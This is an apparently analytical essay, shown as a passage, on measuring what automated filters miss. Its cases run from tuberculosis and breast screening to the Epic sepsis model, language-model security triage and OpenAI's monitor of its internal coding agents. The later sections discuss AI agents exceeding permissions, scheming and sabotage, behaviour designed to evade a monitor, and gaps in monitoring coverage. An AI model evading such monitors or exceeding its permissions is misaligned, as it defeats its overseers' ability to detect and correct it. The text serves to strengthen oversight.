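An operator who runs a single AI filter with one threshold has no more lenient filter to compare it with, but can create one by sending a random tenth of the stream through a copy with a lower threshold. The operator can then examine the items that the copy passes but the main filter would have discarded, which are those just below the usual cut-off. This is random pass-through restricted to near misses, so it can't find a target that the filter scored near zero.

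### Linking discards to later records

Even when a filter discards an item, someone else sometimes records the outcome. In outcome linkage, an auditor keeps a list of discarded items and later matches it against outside records, such as a disease registry, breach reports or customer complaints. The auditor doesn't have to accept any rejects or label thousands of items, but the matches need careful interpretation.

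Suppose the 980,000 discards in the worked example are closed security alerts, 200 of them from real attacks. Half of those attacks lead to a breach report within a year, and the auditor can match 80% of the reports to the right alert, which gives 80 correct matches. But 0.05% of the harmless alerts involve an account that suffers an unrelated breach in the same year, which adds about 490 false matches. The auditor's total of 570 is nearly three times the number of real attacks, while the 80 correct matches cover less than half of them.

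In principle, the auditor can correct for this by using similar accounts that never triggered an alert to estimate how many matches are unrelated breaches. The auditor then subtracts those and divides the rest by 40%, the share of attacks that end up as matches. But if the auditor estimated the unrelated rate at 0.06% instead of 0.05%, the subtraction would give a negative number. It is usually safer to have an expert investigate each match and to report the number confirmed as a lower bound.

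Waiting longer reveals more of the filter's misses, but also more cases that only look like misses. If doctors find a cancer 18 months after a filter cleared the scan, it may have been visible at the time or may have grown since. Screening programmes face this question with every interval cancer (one diagnosed between two screening rounds). The organisation may also have replaced the filter by the time the records are complete.

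Outside data rarely covers all cases evenly. Breach reports describe only attacks that somebody noticed. They also omit attacks that the filter surfaced and an analyst then stopped, so recall can look worse than it is, as with user reports on moderated posts. A rejected borrower appears in repayment records only if another lender approved a loan, possibly on different terms. An applicant who thrives at a rival firm might not have done so in the job that the filter was screening for. Outside data can also fail to improve a model. In Kozodoi and colleagues' test, models trained with credit bureau labels accepted slightly more defaulters than models that ignored the rejects.

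The auditor has to keep names, account numbers or other identifiers from the discarded items from the start, in order to match those items to outcomes later. For rejected applicants, that means storing personal data about people the organisation no longer deals with. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises difficult questions about privacy and consumer protection.

### Appeals and notices

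People who have lost something because of a filter can sometimes report the error, but only if they know about it. A useful notice tells them that an automated system made the decision, what the decision was based on, and how to ask for a human review. Each successful appeal is a confirmed miss, and it often brings information that the filter never had.

Appeals help only when the affected person wants the item reviewed. A rejected applicant may appeal, but an attacker whose alert the system closed won't, and a patient whose scan was wrongly cleared has no reason to. In content moderation, people usually appeal wrongful removals, which are false alarms.

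The number of appeals is also a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose a filter rejects 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly rejected people and 1% of the others appeal, and the reviewers decide every case correctly, they will receive 190 appeals and grant 100. The organisation could then report that it overturns 53% of appealed decisions or that it reversed only 1% of all its rejections, but 10% of the rejections were wrong.

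Comparing the number of successful appeals between groups can be just as misleading. If 20% of wrongly rejected people in one group appeal and 2% in another, the first group will have ten times as many successful appeals for the same number of errors. People with less time, money, fluency or trust in the process are likely to appeal less, so the filter may look more accurate for them than for others even when it isn't.

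Court records have the same problem. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) examines models that predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, where a panel of seven judges decides a case and a larger Grand Chamber may rehear it. Researchers usually treat a panel's ruling as correct if no rehearing followed. But the reheard cases aren't a random subset, and the choice to appeal may depend on the outcome. One could correct for this by assuming that the choice depends only on facts in the data, but nobody can verify that assumption.

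An organisation can get a better estimate by drawing 300 rejects at random, offering each of them a full review, and helping them submit whatever the filter lacked, instead of waiting for complaints. If 240 accept and reviewers reverse 24 of those decisions, the error rate in the sample is between 8% and 28%, depending on how many of the 60 who didn't reply were wrongly rejected. That range is wide, but unlike the 53% and the 1%, it allows for the people who stayed silent.

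## Medical screening and clinical alerts

Wrongly cleared patients don't appeal, so missed cases are found through laboratory tests, later diagnoses and hospital records. How many are found depends mostly on who gets tested.

### Tuberculosis screening

In tuberculosis screening, a high software score on a chest X-ray leads to a molecular test of the person's sputum. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (2026) describes a programme in the Tondo district of Manila that also tests anyone with symptoms, such as fever or a two-week cough, whatever their score. People with a low score and no symptoms usually get no further test.

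*Performance of chest X-ray with computer-aided detection* (Marquez, Carpio and colleagues, 2025) reports on this kind of screening in the Philippines. According to dgdalisay, its data cover four regions over three years and include 40,486 people who had a low score, no symptoms and no confirmatory test.

Those 40,486 people are unverified negatives, and nearly all of them were probably healthy. If 0.1% had tuberculosis, the software and the symptom check together missed about 40 cases, and if 1% did, they missed about 405. The programme's records can't show which estimate is closer.

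The gap also affects the programme's own accuracy figures. In *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of tuberculosis software, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that raising the Philippine threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would increase the share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. They call these "pseudo-estimates" because most people with low scores never had the test. Any cases among the 40,486 would presumably raise both miss rates.

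A study in Uganda shows how sensitive such figures are. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people and found 382 who tested positive. But 83% of those screened scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody asked them for sputum. Sung and colleagues had to assume a rate for them:

| Assumed share of low scorers with tuberculosis | Roughly how many people that is | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 |
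|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that tested everyone | 44 | 89.9% |
| 0.3%, the estimated national rate | 132 | 74.5% |

The software could meet the World Health Organization's 90% sensitivity target or miss one case in four, depending on a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the case rate among people nobody tested. The tests Sung and colleagues ran can't rule out an even lower sensitivity. Among people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2, 0.8% tested positive. If the rate were just as high below 0.1, there would be about 344 more cases and sensitivity would be about 53%. That is a pessimistic extreme, since the rate falls steadily as scores fall.

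### What Lesotho did with the untested

Lesotho's 2019 national tuberculosis survey had the same gap. In *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms*, Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues (2024) tried six ways of filling it. Of the 17,070 people they analysed, only 5,214 had a usable laboratory result, and 142 of those had tuberculosis. Another 11,177 had no symptoms and a normal X-ray, so the survey didn't require a test. The remaining 679 needed a test but had no conclusive result, for instance because they couldn't produce sputum or the culture was contaminated.

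The table shows five of the six methods. Sensitivity and specificity are for the software at a threshold of 13 out of 100.

| Treatment of people without a result | Estimated prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 2.72% | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Count them all as healthy | 0.83% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| Predict results only for the 679 who should have had a test | 0.89% | 89.7% | 74.2% |
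| Predict results for everyone | 1.1% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Model true disease as unknown, allowing for errors in every test | 1.2% | 83.2% | 74.9% |

Vanobberghen and colleagues' best estimate for the country is 0.97%. They use the 2.72% figure, which describes people who had symptoms or a suspicious X-ray, only to show what goes wrong when an analysis drops everyone else.

The sensitivity column matters more for finding misses. The first two methods give prevalence estimates that differ by a factor of three, but their sensitivity estimates are the same because both count the same 142 cases. One method leaves untested people out and the other counts them as healthy, so neither records any misses among them.

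Vanobberghen and colleagues conclude that counting the untested as healthy was reasonable in this survey. They estimate that only about five of the 11,177 had tuberculosis. They based this estimate on people with symptoms, who were supposed to have the laboratory test whatever their X-ray showed. Clinicians had flagged the X-rays of 94.7% of the tuberculosis cases in that group, and the estimate assumes that they flagged the same share of cases among people without symptoms.

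That assumption may be too optimistic. Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, screened 9,914 people in rural South Africa and confirmed 99 cases, most of them in people without symptoms. A radiologist had judged 19 of the 99 X-rays normal. If Lesotho's clinicians had missed symptomless cases at that rate, the untested group would contain about 19 cases instead of five. The clinicians may well have done better, since they were told to flag anything doubtful.

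The survey also contains a small accidental audit. Laboratories tested 128 of the 11,177 people who didn't qualify for testing, though nobody recorded why, and none of the 128 had tuberculosis. Even if they had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with up to about 260 cases among the 11,177.

### How good is the sputum test?

The survey in Lesotho used two laboratory tests, which often disagreed. Of the 142 confirmed cases, 49 were positive only on the molecular test and 30 only on a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium. Either test alone would have missed many cases, even among the people tested.

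In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024) measured this problem directly. They followed 483 adults in Khayelitsha, South Africa, who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. Staff asked everyone for one ordinary sputum sample, as a routine programme would, then used a salt-water mist to help them cough up two or three more. Laboratories ran both molecular tests and cultures.

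All this testing found 23 people who already had tuberculosis. The routine procedure, a molecular test on the first sample, had found seven of them. Of the other 16, seven couldn't produce an ordinary sample, and the test missed the disease in the remaining nine.

The routine test caught about 30% of existing cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 53%. An auditor who uses it to check cleared patients has the same problem as one whose reviewers overlook most targets. Suppose the Philippine programme had tested a random 3,000 of its 40,486 unverified negatives and found nothing. At most about 40 cases could remain if the test were perfect, but the limit rises to about 133 if it catches only 30% of cases.

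A poor reference test also makes the software appear to raise more false alarms than it does. More than 30% of the people in Khayelitsha who had a high score and a negative routine test turned out to have tuberculosis, either on the extra samples or during the following years. In Nigeria, staff went back to people with very high scores whose single sample had tested negative and found 11 more cases, according to *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*.

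Another 38 participants developed tuberculosis over a median follow-up of 4.6 years, half of them more than two years after the X-ray. The software's first scores barely distinguished these people from those who stayed healthy, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.65. Many of them probably had nothing to detect on the day of the X-ray, so counting all 38 as misses would likely overstate the software's errors.

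### Testing a sample of the people the software clears

Like dgdalisay, Chen and colleagues propose running the laboratory test on a sample of people with negative results. They propose a weighted random sample, so a programme could test more of the people who scored just below the threshold.

It could also test more people from groups in which the software does badly. Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which two of three products were 13.4 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV than in people without it. They argue that a low score should never prevent a laboratory test for people with HIV who are at high risk.

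In Uganda, a random sample of 3,000 low scorers would have contained about 3 positives if the true rate was 0.1% and about 9 if it was 0.3%. That difference would usually be enough to tell which assumption was closer.

The main objection is that cartridges for the molecular test are scarce. Testing every symptomless person with a low score would use up a programme's whole supply, as dgdalisay acknowledges, and would defeat the purpose of the software. Testing only a sample would take far fewer cartridges, but still a substantial number. The Ugandan study ran about 7,200 tests, so a sample of 3,000 would have added over 40%. If the team had instead used those 3,000 cartridges on new people who scored above 0.1, it could have expected to find about 160 cases, compared with 3 to 9 in the sample.

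This is a strong argument against large monthly audits, but a much weaker one against a single audit when a programme chooses its threshold, because that choice then applies to everyone it screens. Laboratories can also use fewer cartridges by mixing sputum from several people in one cartridge and retesting individuals only when the mixture is positive. With groups of four and a rate of 0.1%, about 760 cartridges would cover 3,000 people. But mixing dilutes the samples, so the laboratory would have to measure how many weak positives it misses.

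A cheaper check, which uses no cartridges, is to have human readers look at a proportion of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. *Computer-aided detection for chest radiographs in active case finding* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one option. It can catch software faults, such as a bad update or a mishandled image format, but not disease that doesn't show on an X-ray, and the radiologist in rural South Africa saw nothing wrong in about a fifth of confirmed cases.

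Programmes face little outside pressure to do any of this. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance covers how to set a threshold but does not specify any check on negative results, according to dgdalisay, who suggests that international funders could make such a check a condition of their grants.

### Matching X-rays to a disease registry

Where a country records every diagnosed case, researchers can look for missed cases without running new tests. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, ran software on the old X-rays of 93,319 patients in three counties of Yichang, China. They then matched the patients to the national tuberculosis registry, which listed 273 of them as laboratory-confirmed cases. To avoid counting disease that began later as a miss, they used only X-rays from the six months before the diagnosis.

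The software flagged 229 of the 273, and the other 44 scored below its threshold. The radiologists who originally read the X-rays had suspected tuberculosis in only 70. If the clinics used the software as a filter, radiologists would have to read 13,515 X-rays instead of 93,319.

The registry shows that the software missed at least 44 cases, although it flagged all 70 that the radiologists found. Jiang and colleagues read this complete overlap as a sign that the software rarely misses disease, but the radiologists found mainly the obvious cases, which the software was also good at finding. An auditor who had only the two lists and applied capture–recapture would divide 70 by 70 and wrongly conclude that the software finds every case.

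The 44 is itself a minimum, because the registry contains only people whom a doctor eventually tested. It omits patients who recovered, moved away or died without a diagnosis.

### Breast screening and interval cancers

Breast screening has better data on misses because women return for further screening. A cancer that screening overlooks usually causes symptoms before the next appointment or is detected there. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, include some that dense tissue hid and some that had not yet formed at the last scan. Their number is therefore a poor measure of one filter's misses, but it works well for comparing two screening methods if women are randomly assigned to them.

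The Swedish trial MASAI made that comparison. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one read the rest, and the radiologists could see the score. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, after two years of follow-up.

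| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that test. It is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces them.

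Sensitivity here means the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them sooner is a gain if earlier treatment helps. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone.

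Every scan in MASAI still had at least one human reader. When the software gave a scan a low score, one radiologist read it instead of two, which cut the number of readings by 44%. More than four-fifths of the scans in the AI group had exactly one reader. If the software gave a cancer a low score, that radiologist could still see it and recall the woman. MASAI therefore measured how many cancers the software and a radiologist missed together, and its results don't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans.

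Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations by Moshina and colleagues. In a retrospective calculation, sending only the scans that the software rated high-risk to a radiologist would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

A programme with two readers per scan can cut its reading by at most half if it keeps one person on every scan. A cut of 70% leaves 0.6 readings per scan, so at least 40% of women would have no human reader. The 2.7% also includes only cancers that the Norwegian radiologists had caught. It leaves out interval cancers that the radiologists missed, whether or not the software would have flagged them.

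A clinic that stopped reading low-risk scans would still learn about some of its misses from interval cancers, but up to two years late. A blind audit of a random share of those scans would reveal misses sooner.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment with antibiotics improves the chance of survival. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health record software, built a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the risk passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, but few outsiders had tested it.

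Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published such a test that year in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used diagnosis codes, vital signs and laboratory results to identify sepsis in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model's score had reached the alert threshold in 843 of those 2,552 stays, a recall of 33%, and the model had missed the other 1,709. It had also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

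The test was possible because hospital nurses keep taking temperatures and doctors keep ordering blood tests whatever the model's score. The charts of patients without an alert therefore hold much the same kind of information as the charts of those with one, and nobody had to draw a sample or run a new test. By contrast, the file of the symptomless person in Manila ends on the day of the X-ray.

The usual criteria for sepsis depend partly on laboratory results, and the laboratory only runs the tests a doctor orders. If the model raised no alert and the staff suspected nothing, the chart may not contain enough to show that the patient had sepsis. The real number of missed cases could therefore be higher than 1,709.

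Most of those 1,709 patients still received care, because doctors often recognised sepsis on their own. It is more useful for a hospital to know how often the model finds patients whom the staff have overlooked. Wong and colleagues found that the model had flagged 183 patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues (2024) examined how the model's performance depended on timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a study of about 77,000 patients at the same university's hospitals. When they used scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor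 had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for a suspected serious infection. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors were already worried.

A sepsis alert's recall depends on which patients it is meant to find. An alert that arrives after the doctor has started treatment counts as a hit if the target is any patient with sepsis, but not if the target is only patients whose sepsis nobody has recognised yet. Recall is far lower under the second definition.

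Results also varied by place. Daniel Ostermayer and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a specificity of 95.3%. High specificity alone doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that never alerts anyone has a specificity of 100%.

These figures all describe the first version of Epic's model, which the company began to replace in 2022. The news site STAT reported that the second version uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, relies less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and is meant to be trained on each hospital's own patients. Those changes address the main criticisms. But because of the local training, two hospitals running "version 2" may have quite different models. A good result at one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and each hospital has to check its own charts.

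The best time for a hospital to review charts for the model's errors is before it switches the alerts on, while the model runs silently. Once staff act on alerts, the charts become harder to interpret. A patient who gets antibiotics early because of an alert may never become ill enough to meet the criteria for sepsis. The alert would then look like a false alarm in the hospital's records, even though it helped the patient.

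## Security alerts and the monitoring of AI agents

A hospital can check its sepsis alerts against the diagnoses eventually recorded in patients' charts. A security team can check its alerts against logs, but nobody later marks those logs to show whether an attack took place. Unless the attacker does something that people notice, the logs of a missed attack can look much like those of an ordinary day.

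### How an event becomes an alert that someone reads

Security software reduces raw logs to a list of alerts in several stages. CyberMaterial summarises a talk about the pipeline at Sophos, a company that handles security alerts for other organisations:

| Stage | What it does | Alerts left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rules and models pick out about 0.02% of all events | 2.6 billion |
| Grouping | Merges duplicates and related alerts | 251.4 million |
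| Suppression | Drops alerts with a known harmless cause, such as a scan that the customer authorised | 211 million |

Earlier stages, including suppression, remove alerts before a classifier scores the rest. Any stage can miss an attack, but auditing the alerts that the classifier closes checks only the last stage. Suppression alone dropped about 40 million alerts.

Some suppression happens earlier, inside the detection rules. An analyst tired of false alarms about a backup program can add an exception that makes the rule ignore that program. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate and persist. They are harder to audit than closed alerts because there is no alert to sample. If an attacker later misuses the backup program, the only trace is in the raw logs.

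Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detection systems on a simulated company with 26 types of attack, ten of which he wrote after tuning the rules. Tuned detection lost about two thirds of its recall on the new types.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* cites a study of a security team that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from real attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly detected suspicious activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason. A triage filter therefore has to judge whether suspicious activity is normal for that company, and the alert alone often doesn't show this.

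### How often triage closes a real attack

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a Sophos system that predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, mainly from what analysts did with similar alerts before. If the probability is below a threshold, the system closes the alert. Over six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them.

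The system sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, stratified by alert type. Turcotte and colleagues estimate a false-negative rate of 1.36% from this sample. They also keep automatically closed alerts out of the training data, so the classifier doesn't learn from its own decisions.

The number of alerts the system wrongly closed depends on what the 1.36% is a share of. Elsewhere in the paper, the false-negative rate is 100% minus recall. On that definition, the system closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation, and recall would be 98.6%. Analysts investigated about 13% of alerts in the paper's dataset, and if the same share needed investigation here, the system would have wrongly closed roughly 5,700. If the 1.36% is instead the share of closed alerts that were closed wrongly, the number is about 26,000.

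One attack often sets off several alerts, so a wrongly closed alert doesn't always mean a missed attack. Turcotte and colleagues report that in all but two cases, the system correctly surfaced another alert from the same security event. But this finding can cover only the misses they knew about, and they don't give the size of the audit sample.

Both missed events resulted from alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly. The audit has the same weakness, because the classifier imitates analysts, who also label the audit sample. If they all mistake a certain kind of attack for harmless activity, the classifier will close those alerts and the audit will count the closures as correct.

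*How Microsoft Defender Experts uses AI to cut through the noise* (Goel, 2025) reports that AI in Microsoft's managed security service triages half of the noise with "100% precision", and that analysts check everything it classifies as noise. This is much safer than closing incidents automatically, but people still have to look at every discard. The post doesn't give the number of incidents behind the 100% figure. Even a perfect result on 3,000 incidents would be consistent with about one miss in a thousand. The analysts also appear to know the AI's verdict when they check it.

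An earlier system, *Carbon Filter* (2024), reportedly removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones. The 0.1% figure can include only malicious alerts that somebody has identified.

### Language models as triage analysts

Tests of language models give much less consistent results. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested agents built on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The agents could search the surrounding logs before deciding. Across five ways of organising the investigation, they wrongly dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

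The transcripts help explain why. Agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless, although they may have searched in the wrong place. When its searches found no records, one design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Asking the agents to review their own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

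The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier designs.

The improvement is large, but the test is a poor guide to real miss rates. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms.

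Canale used a more varied set of attacks. The language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also erased 31% to 44% of the attacks, meaning that no alert about them reached an analyst. In his recommended design, alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts and the model filters only the rest. With this design, the model erased none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated runs, but it erased four attacks in three new runs.

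Even so, the full system surfaced only 61% of attacks in the first three runs. The model discarded no attacks, so the earlier stages must have lost the other 39%. An audit of the alerts the model closed would therefore have found no missed attacks.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a better result for an incident-response agent, which missed 14 of 475 real attacks (2.9%) but wrongly escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). At that false-alarm rate, a team that gets 100,000 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, would have to read about 27,000 of them. False alarms seem manageable in the test because about 60% of its cases were real attacks.

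A filter can also do worse than chance. *CT0* (2026) tested a model that ranked 47,064 groups of alerts using little more than the name of the rule and a rough count. When reviewers could read about a quarter of the groups, the model's ranking surfaced 6.0% of those linked to attacks. Random selection would have surfaced about 25%, and ranking by number of alerts surfaced 42.4%. Groups linked to attacks were about five times as common among the discarded groups as among the surfaced ones. An auditor would have been wrong to assume that this filter was at least better than random, though that assumption usually seems safe.

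### Incidents in which a dismissed alert mattered

There are few public accounts of a breach in which software closed the decisive alert. The two events at Sophos are documented examples, but Turcotte and colleagues don't say what the attackers did or how the customers were affected, only that the events were reported afterwards and the labels corrected.

The better-known cases involve alerts that people dismissed or ignored. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, where security software raised alerts about the malware but staff didn't stop it. Thieves took about 40 million payment card numbers.

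In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in software company 3CX's desktop phone app. Security products began flagging the app about a week before the company confirmed the breach, but some customers assumed the alerts were false alarms because the app came from a trusted supplier. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses this case to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before closing an alert. A filter trained on those customers' decisions could have learned to close such alerts.

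Wrong closures can also come from the software that protects individual computers. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that among machines that live scans found to be infected, this software had already marked 51% as "mitigated". To calculate what share of "mitigated" verdicts are wrong, one would also need to know how many machines the software marked that way in total.

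Published cases are probably scarce for several reasons. Companies that disclose a breach usually describe what the attackers took, not what happened to each alert. Admitting that a product closed an alert about the attack could expose the company or its supplier to a lawsuit. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether this happened if the company has deleted its closed alerts. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that automatic closures are safe.

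### Searching old logs with new rules

When someone learns to recognise a new kind of attack, a team that has kept its raw logs can check whether it missed earlier cases. In this retrospective search, the team writes a detection rule for the attack, runs it on the old logs, and investigates the matches.

The SolarWinds breach led to many searches of old logs. In December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates that SolarWinds had released for its network software since March. FireEye published details of the code and the internet addresses it contacted, so organisations could search months of logs for them.

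A retrospective search can show where in the pipeline the misses happened. Suppose a new rule, run on six months of logs, leads to 30 confirmed attacks:

| What happened at the time | Attacks |
|---|---|
| An alert reached an analyst | 12 |
| Triage closed the alert | 10 |
| No alert existed, because no rule matched or an exception suppressed it | 8 |

Triage surfaced 12 of the 22 attacks of this kind that reached it, or 55%, while the whole pipeline surfaced 12 of 30, or 40%. Sampling closed alerts could have uncovered the 10 attacks that triage closed, but not the 8 that never reached it.

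These figures may not apply to other attacks. People often write new rules because an attack got past the old ones, so the matches are likely to include more misses than usual. The search also can't find an attack that nobody has yet learned to recognise.

The logs have to go back far enough, too. *CORTEX* cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days may have nothing left to search by the time it learns what to look for. Companies should also keep the verdict on each alert and the version of the filter that gave that verdict.

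Analysts can look for missed attacks without waiting for a new rule. SecurityBrief UK describes guidance that recommends reviewing automatically closed low-severity alerts and hunting for threats. In a hunt, an analyst starts from a hypothesis about what an attacker might be doing and searches the logs for evidence. Hunts can find attacks that no alert covered, but because the analyst chooses where to look, the results can't be used to estimate how many attacks remain.

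### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

AI companies now use similar filters on AI agents. A second AI system, the monitor, reads the transcript of an agent's work and decides whether a person should see it.

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the conversation, the agent's written reasoning and its actions, then gives suspicious cases a category and a severity level. People see only the interactions that appear problematic.

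Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were provoking bad behaviour as a test. No real session triggered the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, and others that nobody had reported.

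These results show that the monitor finds problems that people would otherwise overlook. They provide much less information about how many it misses, and OpenAI says that it can't yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on real traffic.

The absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that no such behaviour occurred or that the monitor didn't recognise it. Without confirmed real cases, only planted cases can test the monitor at that level. OpenAI reports a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but notes that the test is easier than real use in several respects.

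The match with employee reports is the best evidence about misses, because the reports come from outside the monitor. Its strength depends on the number of reports, which Tarre doesn't give. With 10 reports, we could be 95% confident only that recall on such cases is at least 74%, and with 30, that it is at least 90.5%. Employees also report only what they notice, which may be the most obvious misbehaviour, like the tuberculosis cases that radiologists spotted in Yichang.

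A reader raised this objection when an OpenAI researcher presented the work online. The reader called employee reports "a pretty low bar" and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against behaviour designed to escape it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to think of such behaviour, and that the monitor should detect the planning because the models' reasoning is currently easy to read. The researcher added that deliberately testing the monitor's limits was a high priority.

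That is a reasonable answer about deliberate concealment, as long as the models' reasoning stays readable. It doesn't address ordinary misses, such as when an agent carelessly exceeds its permissions and neither the employee nor the monitor recognises this as a problem.

Another reader worried about using OpenAI's latest model to monitor itself. The researcher said that several monitors, including older models, check each session. This should help, though models from one company tend to make the same errors.

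A random sample of unflagged sessions would be more informative, but it would have to be large. If there were 20 million sessions, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 and find no misses to rule out 1,000 misses overall. If they read 3,000 and found none, as many as 20,000 misses could remain.

The monitor also doesn't cover all sessions. OpenAI says less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, is outside the system. With 20 million sessions, that could be almost 20,000 unmonitored sessions, or about 20 times the number of moderate alerts. Since these setups differ from the rest, the monitored sessions may be a poor guide to what happens in the unmonitored ones.

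The researcher also said that, as far as they knew, other laboratories were doing worse at monitoring, but this is the impression of someone at a competing laboratory, not a measurement.

### A judge that noticed the defects

Zhang and colleagues show that a monitor can detect a problem without reporting it. The automated check on their ordering chatbot caught only about one in five recurring problems. The conversations came from a test generator that favoured difficult situations, so real customers might have run into fewer of these problems.

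A language model scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, matched the brand's tone and personalised its replies. The model could also write a note about a suspected bug, and did so for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The model filed 113 of those under the brand's tone because no category fitted better.

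The judge's notes described many of the defects, but none of the 125 notes caused a conversation to fail. The final check discarded both the scores and the notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't answer or broke a fixed rule.

This suggests an easy first step in auditing an AI monitor, which is to search the written explanations of cleared items for descriptions of a problem. This search will find only defects that the monitor detected, so it can't replace a random sample.

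Changing the final check wouldn't fix everything. The judge was worst at problems that depend on several parts of a conversation. In one test, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. A judge that evaluates only the tone of the last reply can't determine whether the agent handled this safely.

### Estimating the recall of transcript scanners

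Mohl and colleagues measured how well AI scanners find flaws in tests of AI agents, such as a task whose answer the agent can look up. For each test, they aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The table shows the share of confirmed flaws that each scanner caught, first unweighted among the checked transcripts and then with the weights applied.

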